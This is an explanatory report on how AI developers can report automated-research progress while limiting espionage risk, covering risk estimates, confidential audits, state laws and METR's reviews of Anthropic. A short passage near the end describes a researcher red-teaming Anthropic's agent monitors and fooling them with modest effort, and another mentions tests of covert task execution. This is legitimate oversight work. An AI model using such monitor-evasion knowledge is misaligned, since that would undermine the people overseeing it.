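No public data show whether spies now concentrate on fewer people. OpenAI's researcher at the 90th percentile uses roughly 12 times as much agent computing as the median one. This is consistent with a few people now directing much of the work, but heavy users do not necessarily know valuable secrets. Meta's bonuses show that rivals already valued certain individuals highly in 2025, before much of the automation that developers have since reported. Chan and colleagues suggest the spread of salaries and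 the spread of compute budgets as measures of performance, but publishing either for a small team would still be unwise because the top figure may identify one person.

### Reasons to name people

Researchers build careers on public credit. Meta's search shows how much a well-cited paper can be worth to its author, and staff who cannot publish lose some bargaining power. This benefits their employer, which can keep them more easily and pay them less. When a developer says it withholds names for security, its staff can fairly ask whether it would do the same if nobody were trying to hire them.

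The public also has a reason to know who is in charge. Chan and colleagues warn that if far fewer people work on AI research, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. Senior executives are already well known, so a spy usually learns little from the name of the person who approved a training run or a safety exception. The engineers who carried out the decision can stay anonymous.

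Secrecy about teams can help or harm a whistleblower. The sentence "a member of the experiment-choice team raised a concern" leaves colleagues with only 12 suspects, whereas Reuters' description of its five sources on OpenAI's security could fit many people. But a whistleblower who goes public has to show that they worked on the project, and the company can more easily cast doubt on them if it has never acknowledged the team.

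Suspicion based on nationality harms many innocent people to catch very few spies. If 300 of the invented developer's researchers came from one country and three were spies, treating the whole group as suspects would wrong 297 people. It would also miss spies from elsewhere, and the Five Eyes bulletin is about Chinese attempts to recruit the alliance's own nationals. People who feel distrusted may be less willing to report that someone has approached them or threatened their family, and such reports are often the only warning a company gets.

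Google and OpenAI had stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants by 2024, according to Asia Financial. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI later tightened its controls on sensitive information. Role-based access controls protect against dishonest employees of any nationality.

### What the developer can do, and what it costs

The invented developer should replace its team line with "research tooling, about 200 staff". It can publish its total research headcount, which outsiders can already estimate from LinkedIn. For other lines, it could set a minimum, for example by reporting no group smaller than 50 and rounding every figure to the nearest 50. No minimum is safe in all cases, because 50 people on an unusual project are easier to find than 50 people in general engineering. Overseers would lose detail about small teams, which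 they may care about most, so the developer could give a regulator the exact headcounts in confidence.

A report that has to mention a person can often give their role instead of their name. This fails if only one employee holds the role, since anyone with access to LinkedIn could identify "the head of experiment automation". Leaving out names also makes it harder to hold people responsible for decisions, so it suits technical staff better than executives.

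Delayed credit is a compromise between secrecy and careers. The developer might name a project's contributors after a year, or once the method is public. Contributors who change jobs before then cannot cite their best work, and junior staff are hurt most because they have little else to show. The developer could reduce the harm with references that confirm the quality of someone's work without describing it. A fixed delay can also end while the method is still secret. Publishing the names then reveals to spies which people know the method, and makes old reports that mentioned the team easier to interpret.

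Before publishing anything about a small team, the developer should show its members the wording and let them object, since they may know of a talk or an old paper that would identify them. The developer should also explain to them how fake consultants work and whom to call after a suspicious offer or a threat to relatives. This takes time and may frighten people, and if only the team of 12 were warned, the rest of the company would learn that the team matters. The developer can avoid singling the team out by giving all research staff the same training. It should make clear in the training that staff may still accept another job or talk to a regulator, because otherwise they may take the training as a warning against doing either.

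## Estimating how much a disclosure adds to the risk

After removing the riskiest lines from its report, the invented developer still has to judge how much danger remains. It can estimate the added risk, which is the rise in expected loss that a disclosure causes over and above baseline leakage:

added risk = V × (P₁ − P₀)

V is the loss a theft would cause. P₁ is the chance that someone steals the secret if the developer discloses the progress, and P₀ is the chance if the developer does not. Both cover only the period in which the secret stays useful, because a later theft would not harm the developer.

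Suppose losing its best secret would cost the developer $500 million. In the earlier narrowing example, a foreign service that knew nothing about the 40 projects had a 3% chance of stealing the valuable one. That chance rose to 15% once the developer reported that its largest gain came from reinforcement learning. The disclosure therefore added 12 percentage points, or $60 million in expected losses. Reporting that AI leads 30% of research tasks adds nothing, because it rules out none of the 40 projects. Naming the project could raise the chance from 3% to about 76%, adding up to $365 million in expected losses.

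The result depends heavily on what the service already knows. Suppose a dishonest employee has told it that the secret is in one of ten projects, and those ten include all eight reinforcement learning projects. If the service attacks four of the ten, it has a 40% chance of including the right one and a 12% chance of getting the secret. The report then cuts the list to eight, which raises the chance of getting the secret to 15%. That adds only 3 percentage points, or $15 million.

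Inside knowledge can also make a report more useful. If only four of the employee's ten projects were in reinforcement learning, the report would narrow the service's targets to those four, and the service could attack them all. The chance of theft would rise 18 points, from 12% to 30%, which is a larger increase than the report gives a service that starts with no information. A report adds little risk when it repeats what a spy already knows and much more when it supplies a different kind of clue. Since the developer rarely knows what spies know, it should calculate the added risk for both cases.

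V is the hardest number to set. The cost of the experiments that a thief could skip gives a minimum, but it leaves out lost sales. A government would also estimate V differently from a company. If a method passes from one American developer to another, the US government would see much of the first company's loss offset by the second company's gain. If the method goes to a hostile state, the government would count that state's gain as a loss and might add military consequences.

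The thief's resources affect V too. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026) describes leaked comments in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. A stolen method that cuts the computing needed for training by a fifth would let 16,000 chips do the work of 20,000, still only a tenth of what he said he needed. A rival with 170,000 chips could use the same method to do the work of more than 200,000, which would give the developer a new competitor at the frontier.

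### How a delay changes the result

Suppose the secret stays useful for 12 months and the service's chance of stealing it grows evenly over the year, by 0.25 percentage points a month without a report and 1.25 with one. The report then adds one percentage point for each month the secret remains useful after publication, so delaying the report by six months halves the added chance.

Delaying the report also delays any theft it causes, and by then the secret may have lost much of its value. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the value falls steadily from $500 million to zero over the year.

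| Delay before publication | Added chance of theft | Added risk if the secret keeps its full value all year | Added risk if its value falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | $60 million | $30 million |
| 3 months | 9 points | $45 million | $17 million |
| 6 months | 6 points | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| 9 months | 3 points | $15 million | $2 million |

Delaying disclosure reduces the risk less for secrets that stay useful for longer. If the same chances built up over three years instead of one, waiting six months would cut the added chance only from 12 points to 10. The developer therefore has to estimate how long each secret will stay useful before choosing a delay. A single waiting period for every item in the report will be too short for some and too long for others.

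Spies also need time to act. If an intelligence service takes six months to recruit someone, a report published five months before a secret becomes public is too late to help steal that secret. But the recruit would still be in place to steal the next one, so the developer should be more hesitant to publish anything that will still be true next year, such as which team makes the most discoveries.

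Automated research may shorten the life of secrets. According to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued in a talk published on 13 November 2026 that secrecy will protect companies less well than it used to. The article attributes this to rivals being able to reach the same technology with AI instead of stealing it. If a rival's agents would find a method within four months anyway, a three-month delay removes three-quarters of the added chance. But a report that could guide a spy could also guide those agents. A rival that learns where the largest gain came from can point its agents at that area, and the developer loses its advantage as it would through theft. P₁ and P₀ should include this kind of loss.

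### The case that secrets leak anyway

If thieves already have nearly everything, P₀ is close to 100% and no report can raise it much. In an extreme version of this view, the investor Marc Andreessen said he assumed that American AI laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the remark. Nobody has publicly shown that Andreessen's assumption is true.

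The recent break-ins make a milder version easy to believe. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, summarising a Vox article, reports that security researchers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in 72 hours and that Cathedral Systems reached Anthropic's Slack in less than 12. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that employees' conversations can show how a company trains its models even if the intruder never gets the weights.

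The most detailed estimates of leakage come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI and supports far more openness than any developer has offered. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, and that almost all AI research be made public while model weights and some data stay secret. A supplement on transparency gives the group's guesses for how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements.

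| Arrangement | What could leave the research site | Guessed share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results, open to everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports by auditors, with redactions, and researchers who come and go | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with outsiders | 14% |

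Even when almost everything is public, a third of the progress stays with the developer because, according to the paper, some advances are hard to transfer. A publication can describe a better model architecture but can't contain an enormous collection of training environments, and software tuned to one company's hardware may be little use on another's. The paper predicts that under filtered transparency, most leaks would come from researchers who carry methods out in their heads.

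The authors call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts. They would welcome forecasts from experts, including on how quickly the methods would leak, since their own figures cover no stated period. They kept revising the scenario's supplements until at least 23 September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, so the numbers may change.

The guesses have two further limits as inputs to the formula. First, they describe research sites under a treaty that does not exist. No major developer is known to keep all its researchers and chips inside one guarded boundary, so leakage today could be higher than 47% even with no disclosure. Second, the guesses are shares of progress, while the formula needs the chance of losing a particular secret. The two would match only if every secret were equally likely to leak, but valuable secrets probably attract both more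 spies and better protection.

Even so, the differences between the guesses are useful. Going from filtered reports to publishing nearly everything adds 20 points, while confining the researchers and stopping the reports removes 33. On this view, unconfined researchers are a bigger problem than publications. A quarterly report reveals a tiny fraction of what publishing nearly everything would, so it should add far less than 20 points.

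The authors recommend openness because they think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret AI projects, and that regulation would improve if outside experts could check the companies' safety arguments against the evidence. Their case does not depend on leaks doing little harm. They also expect companies to race less if any new method immediately becomes available to everyone. They therefore see a benefit in some of what a developer would count as a loss, because it stops one company from pulling far ahead. To limit what covert projects gain, they would steer progress towards larger training runs and away from new methods. In one branch of their scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips when the world has about 200 million, so it advances slowly even with leaked methods.

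A company that publishes on its own gets few of these benefits, since its rivals could read its methods without revealing theirs. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member who would like to see the plan adopted, acknowledges that governments would have to force the companies into "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP", and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure does little harm because everything has already leaked, since the United States would then have no lead to give up.

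### The case that secrets can be guarded

Aschenbrenner agreed in 2024 that the laboratories were leaking badly. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between projects, and that a spy could learn a lot at parties in San Francisco. But he thought the laboratories could fix this. Many employees may need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens need the details that make it work, which is few enough for a laboratory to vet and monitor.

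His best evidence comes from trading firms. People there told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets and stay profitable. He also answers the complaint that security slows research. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own may fall behind its competitors, but if all American laboratories accepted it, the country would still advance at 90% of its pace and keep the resulting lead instead of having everything stolen.

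Aschenbrenner puts a very high value on the secrets. Situational Awareness assumes that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Two years of such progress is worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. Aschenbrenner estimated that American export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, so one year of leaked progress would offset that increase in cost. By Liang's figures, he needed 12.5 times as many chips as Huawei could supply, and a tenfold gain from stolen methods would have closed most of that gap.

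These multiples are too high for a decision about one report. They apply to all the secrets that the leading laboratories build up over several years, and they assume that rivals would discover almost none of them independently, which DeepSeek's quick response to o1 makes doubtful. The comparison with trading firms is also imperfect, because a trading firm sells no product that competitors can distil and, outside California, can often bar departing staff from joining a rival temporarily.

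The tighter security that Aschenbrenner expected has not fully arrived either. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from that forecast. Since the arrest at OpenAI, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been tightening their rules, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka şirketleri sırlarını korumak için casuslarla kedi fare mücadelesi veriyor*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Some technology companies now teach staff to wipe whiteboards after meetings and warn them about people who use friendship or romance to get information. These are the basic precautions Aschenbrenner thought any company could manage, and they fall far short of the isolated data centres he considered necessary against a determined state.

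Developers make a narrower version of his argument when they defend what they withhold, as Anthropic did over the cuts to METR's November report. Mondaq's *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?*, a legal commentary for companies, warns that rules requiring disclosure for safety or oversight "may conflict with trade secret protections". Information that becomes public is no longer a trade secret, so a developer forced to publish a method could no longer sue others for misappropriation if they used it. Many recent damage awards in trade secret cases have exceeded $100 million.

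This objection is strong against a rule that would require the paragraph on the technique, but weak against one that would require the speed-up figure, which nobody can use to train a model. Companies also have commercial reasons to call things secret, so a regulator could ask an objecting developer how many of its projects would still fit the description after publication. A developer that cannot answer has probably not estimated the added risk.

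### Why better security can make reports more sensitive

Both arguments are partly right, because the added risk depends on how the developer stores its secrets. The table applies the narrowing example to three versions of the same company. In the first, all 40 projects share one repository, and one break-in, with a 30% chance of success, would expose them all. In the other two, the service has to attack each project separately and can attack four.

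| Security | Chance of theft without the report | Chance with the report | Added by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared repository, 30% chance of breaking in | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Separate projects, 30% chance of success per attempt | 3% | 15% | 12 points |
| Separate projects, 3% chance of success per attempt | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |

At the first company, the report would tell a thief nothing new, though it would save some reading time. People who say disclosure is harmless because everything leaks have this situation in mind. But low added risk can be a sign of poor security, and it is a bad reason to keep the shared repository. The second company is safer after publishing the report than the first is without publishing anything.

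Aschenbrenner's view fits the move from the first company to the second. Once a developer separates its projects, a thief has to choose between them, so advice on where to look becomes valuable. A developer that has just improved its access controls should therefore review wording that was safe to use the year before. If it then makes each attempt much harder, as in the third company, the added risk falls again.

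The thief's ability also matters. A leading intelligence service that already reads the team's files gains nothing from the report. A capable service with no informant gains 12 percentage points. A small criminal group that can attack only one project, with a 10% chance of success, goes from 0.25% to 1.25%. Its odds improve fivefold, but it gains only one percentage point because its attacks usually fail. The main beneficiaries are therefore skilled thieves who lack inside information, such as a medium-sized state or a well-funded rival willing to break the law, and an analysis limited to China's best spies would leave them out.

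### Whether openness improves security

Computer security specialists have long argued that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy steals its design. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it. Hiding a flaw does not fix it, and a company that depends on nobody finding it may feel safer than it is. Outside researchers can find such flaws if the company lets them look, and other companies can then avoid the same mistake.

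For an AI developer, this is a good argument for being open about security measures. Outsiders who know how a company controls access or monitors its agents can test those controls, as the researchers who broke into OpenAI accounts did before reporting the problem. The argument also applies to the narrowing example, where the 3% baseline depends almost entirely on the service not knowing which of the 40 projects matters. One talkative employee could reveal that, so the developer should protect its best project as if spies already knew which one it was.

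The argument does not apply to the research secret itself. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the cipher's design because the key remained secret and the user could change it. A valuable training method is more like the key, since publishing it does not make it stronger. Unlike a key, though, it cannot be replaced with another that works equally well. Hall and colleagues do not claim that the argument applies here. They write about transparency about AI systems rather than how to secure them, and they state that their principles do not require a company to disclose every detail.

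Delaying publication also works differently for software flaws and training methods. People who find a software flaw usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Once the flaw is fixed, the information is much less useful to an attacker. No comparable fix makes a training method useless to a thief, so waiting helps only as the method becomes outdated or widely known. The benefit of openness also depends on people using it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly. Outsiders can't test a quarterly speed-up figure in this way.

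### Coarse figures and detailed ones

Some advocates of more reporting would decide what to disclose by type of information. IFP, an American think tank, argues in a 2026 report on automated research that AI companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures of progress, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. It would be more careful with breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies cannot match, and would reserve some particularly sensitive information for the US government. It also thinks the public's interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. IFP would leave most of this reporting voluntary and mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk.

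The argument is persuasive for broad figures, because P₁ and P₀ are equal if rivals already know something. IFP also points out that detailed publication used to be normal in the industry. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its training compute, data and architecture.

However, IFP's own list of what companies should publish includes some detailed information. It covers compute use by task, the data used for training, the rate of discoveries, and the contribution of each driver of progress, such as algorithmic improvements or reinforcement learning. Rivals may learn nothing new from a figure for the whole industry, but they learn what a company has found from the same figure for that company alone. IFP does not explain how to tell a harmless company figure from a sensitive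 one, and the category names don't settle it, since "contribution of algorithmic improvements" could mean a single percentage or a list of 20 techniques.

Even some people who want total transparency support starting with coarse disclosures. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of compute allocation, which are far narrower than opening up all research, and called them "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier".

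### How harmless reports combine

A coarse figure can become sensitive when a spy combines it with others. The five categories on IFP's list are general AI capabilities, abilities relevant to AI research, each company's automation of its research, its handling of risks and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. Different staff would probably write the reports on these categories, and they might check only their own.

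Suppose the invented developer publishes three items in one year. A compute report suggests that the valuable secret is in reinforcement learning, which leaves eight of the 40 projects. A jump in the speed-up figure suggests that the team finished in the third quarter, which leaves ten of the 40. An incident report mentions agents that choose their own experiments, and 12 of the 40 projects use such agents. The valuable project is in all three groups.

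Taken separately, the three reports would give the service a 15%, 12% and 10% chance of theft, which are increases of 12, 9 and 7 points over the baseline. But the service would look for projects that fit all three. If fitting one report doesn't make a project more likely to fit another, fewer than one of the other 39 projects would fit all three on average, so the service would usually be left with one or two candidates. With two, it could make two attempts on each and have a 51% chance of success, and with one, the chance would again be about 76%. Together, the reports would therefore add between 48 and 73 points, compared with 28 if their separate effects are summed.

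The effect depends on how much the clues overlap. If the lists of 10 and 12 both contained all eight reinforcement learning projects, the three reports together would leave the same eight projects as the compute report alone, and the chance would stay at 15%. So ten reports that all point only to reinforcement learning may be safer than three that give a field, a date and a working method.

The developer can check for this by keeping a record of everything outsiders can already read about its research, including job advertisements, interviews with executives and auditors' reports. Before each new publication, someone who knows all 40 projects should count how many still fit every clue. If 20 remain, the service's chance is 6%, which is 3 points above the baseline and worth $15 million in the example. If only four remain, the chance is 30%, and the developer should make the newest item vaguer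 or hold it back.

A developer cannot take back what it has already published, so each clue reduces how much more it can safely disclose. Boasting in an interview about which team made a breakthrough, for example, might make it too risky to disclose a figure that the regulator wanted. It makes sense for the developer to decide first which figures overseers need most, and then check whether its marketing would add too much risk on top of them.

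## Choosing who receives the report and what is left out

A regulator may need a figure that would be dangerous to publish, so the hypothetical developer can send different parts of its report to different readers. The table lists five ways to do this, from the widest audience to the narrowest. The last three are forms of confidential reporting, in which a government body or an auditor receives information that it must not publish.

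| Channel | Who can check the claims | Who can leak them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone, but only against other public information | Nobody, because no secret remains | Everything in the report |
| Redacted public version | Anyone, for the passages that remain | The developer's staff | The remaining text and the stated reasons for the gaps |
| Outside auditor | The auditor, against the internal records it can see | The developer's staff and the auditor's | The auditor's opinion |
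| Government body | Officials, if they have the powers and the expertise | The developer's staff, officials and any agency they share it with | Often nothing, or a yearly summary |
| Inspection on the premises, with no copy taken | The inspector, who may also test systems | The developer's staff, and the inspector from memory | The inspector's opinion |

One auditor with access to the underlying staff surveys and project records could find out whether AI makes research run 1.5 times faster, as a report might claim. Publishing the number to millions of people wouldn't make the check more thorough, because they couldn't see that evidence.

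Unlike auditors, officials can demand answers, and they may have information that auditors cannot get, such as classified facts about weapons that a safety test needs. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (March 2025) urged the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. Few officials could check such a measurement today. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would do much of this work, at least $84 million a year.

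### What a confidential copy costs

Giving someone a confidential copy adds risk in proportion to the chance that it leaks. In the earlier example, losing the best secret would cost the developer $500 million, and a foreign service had a 3% chance of stealing it anyway. Publishing the paragraph on the technique in full would raise that chance to 100%, adding $485 million in expected losses. If the developer gave the paragraph only to an auditor, and a spy had a 5% chance of getting the auditor's copy, the added expected loss would be 5% of $485 million, or about $24 million. If an inspector read it on the developer's premises instead, with a 1% chance of a leak, the added loss would be about $5 million. These leak rates are invented, and a real developer would have to guess its own.

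Publicly reporting that the largest gain came from reinforcement learning added $60 million in the same example. A brief public hint can therefore be more dangerous than the full secret stored securely by an auditor.

Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. If a government body also received the paragraph and had a 10% chance of leaking it, and the two leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%. The added risk would be about $70 million, more than that of the public hint.

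### What the laws require

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice.

| Law | Reports on internal use of AI | What a developer may remove from public documents | Public-records requests |
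|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | Summaries are exempt |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | Summaries are exempt |
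| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | The same, to the state's emergency management agency | The same | Summaries and audit papers are exempt |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No regular report on internal use alone | The code allows cuts to published summaries to protect security and commercial secrets | Officials can refuse requests that would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest |

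None of these laws requires a developer to report its speed-up figure, the share of research that AI leads, or how it divides its research compute. The state summaries cover catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A summary might mention automated research if the developer's own risk assessment does. Otherwise, AI could take over most of a company's research without the summary mentioning it.

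The August 2025 version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* would have required developers to publish these assessments, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). A later analysis by the California Legislature records that lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. As a result, the state still gets some information about the risks from models that only the company uses, but the public does not.

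New York also replaced the first version of its law. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but section 1422 is what requires them. The legislature plainly meant to protect these reports, but a developer should ask its lawyers before putting anything sensitive in one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

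European law is less likely to cover a model that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act does not apply to research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. When it does apply, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, including the computing power used for training, and to give the European Commission's AI Office this information on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets it contains. The code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they assess a model's risks, but a company can describe that ability without saying how much of its own research the model does.

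Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a yearly outside audit. The audits start in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see everything it reasonably needs, including the full text of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

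The state sees less than the auditor. The developer sends it a redacted audit report, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, but gives the state no right to obtain one. The redactions protect the developer's secrets from a government leak, but officials have to trust the auditor about what was redacted. The audit examines only whether the developer has complied with the act's safety rules, so it would not check the speed-up figure.

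### What METR learned from confidential access

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn from unpublished evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the public report, none of them thought it could.

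Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with staff, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. With this, METR could see how weak the survey was. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. One heading referred to abilities that the company did not expect to see within three months, which may have nudged people towards low answers.

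METR also found a mistake in the published result. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after being contacted. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The original review, summarised by METR (2026), treated this as a significant issue, but METR dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

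METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown this. It based its own view partly on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A reader with only the original report would have had good reason to doubt a conclusion that was probably right.

Anthropic had also let METR read five passages it had cut from the public version of its Sabotage Risk Report on the same model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the cuts fairly balanced those reasons against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had cited intellectual property for four of the cuts and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the four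 contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth also concerned operational security. It accepted all five cuts overall, but thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside.

The five passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions seem to have mattered more, because several led METR to withdraw or soften a criticism. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that an automated check for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of the settings in which it trained the model. It also said that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had some problems with its method. METR published both facts in its review.

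Redaction rules require a developer to give a reason for blacking out a sentence, but they do not cover information the developer never included. The section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### How far an auditor can be trusted

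METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not be certain that Anthropic had put no pressure on the five employees, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, but did not, and it could also veto publication. A veto could leave the public with only the favourable reviews. Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, since people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

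*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's two reviews of early 2026 are closer to the lower end, because METR worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. An auditor working this way can catch a miscounted survey but might not detect invented survey results.

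How an auditor receives documents also affects the risk of a leak. METR limited the supplement to a small team, which discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Cathedral Systems later claimed to have broken into Anthropic's Slack. Nothing suggests that Cathedral Systems reached the shared channel, but a thief can learn as much from messages about secret evidence as from the evidence itself.

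Inspection on the premises avoids some of these problems, and METR has used it to learn things it could not have learned by reading a report. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which now have fixes.

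Anthropic described specific monitoring weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its August risk report. According to the blog post, the company wanted to keep these details out of search indexes and AI training data. This is a sensible precaution, because a future model might learn from a public description how to avoid its monitors.

A ban on copies makes some checks harder. An inspector who can take nothing away cannot redo a calculation at the office, and may not remember last quarter's compute split well enough to notice a change. The developer could let inspectors keep notes in a locked file on its premises and read them again at the next visit. Banning notes altogether would reduce the chance of a leak a little further, but inspectors might then be unable to check anything complicated.

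### The dismissals at OpenAI

Information can also reach a safety organisation without the company's permission. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them worked on AI safety. According to Information Age, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. Press reports suggested they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The BBC reported that some of the material was an analysis of OpenAI's models by an "external organisation".

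Information Age includes no statement from the researchers, so its account leaves open whether they dispute the facts or believed a safety problem justified sharing the material. It also does not show that anyone hostile received the material. The case is evidence that OpenAI will dismiss staff for using an unapproved channel, but it is very weak evidence that safety organisations leak to spies.

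Whistleblower laws might not protect the person making the report. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list private safety organisations as recipients. Lawmakers also removed contractors from its protections before passing it. Illinois's definition of a "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds tools for automated research may not qualify, even if they are the first to notice a problem.

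The hypothetical developer should decide in advance which outside organisations may receive which information, and who can approve an urgent request. It should also let employees speak to the auditor without a manager present. An employee who thinks the quarterly report is misleading would then have a lawful way to tell someone who already has permission to see the evidence. Otherwise the employee can only keep quiet or break the rules, and an employee who breaks them is likely to use a personal account that the security team cannot protect.

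### When redaction hides embarrassment

A developer might redact a passage because it would help a rival or because it makes the company look bad, and the public cannot tell which. Trade secrecy is a convenient excuse because almost anything about unpublished research has some commercial value. If the invented developer's speed-up figure fell from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, it could hide the disappointing result by claiming that the figure was too sensitive to publish.

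Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For 11 months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic could have tried to withhold this on public safety grounds. Its decision to publish counts in its favour, but readers cannot tell from it what the company removed elsewhere in the report.

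The three state laws contain two remedies. A developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, and must keep the removed text for five years. Giving reasons takes little effort and makes careless cuts easier to spot, but the reason can itself be a clue. Writing "trade secret about reinforcement learning" would show spies which field to search, a detail the report had left out. The laws allow for this by requiring a description only as far as the concern behind the redaction permits. "Trade secret" would be enough for the public, and the auditor could see the rest.

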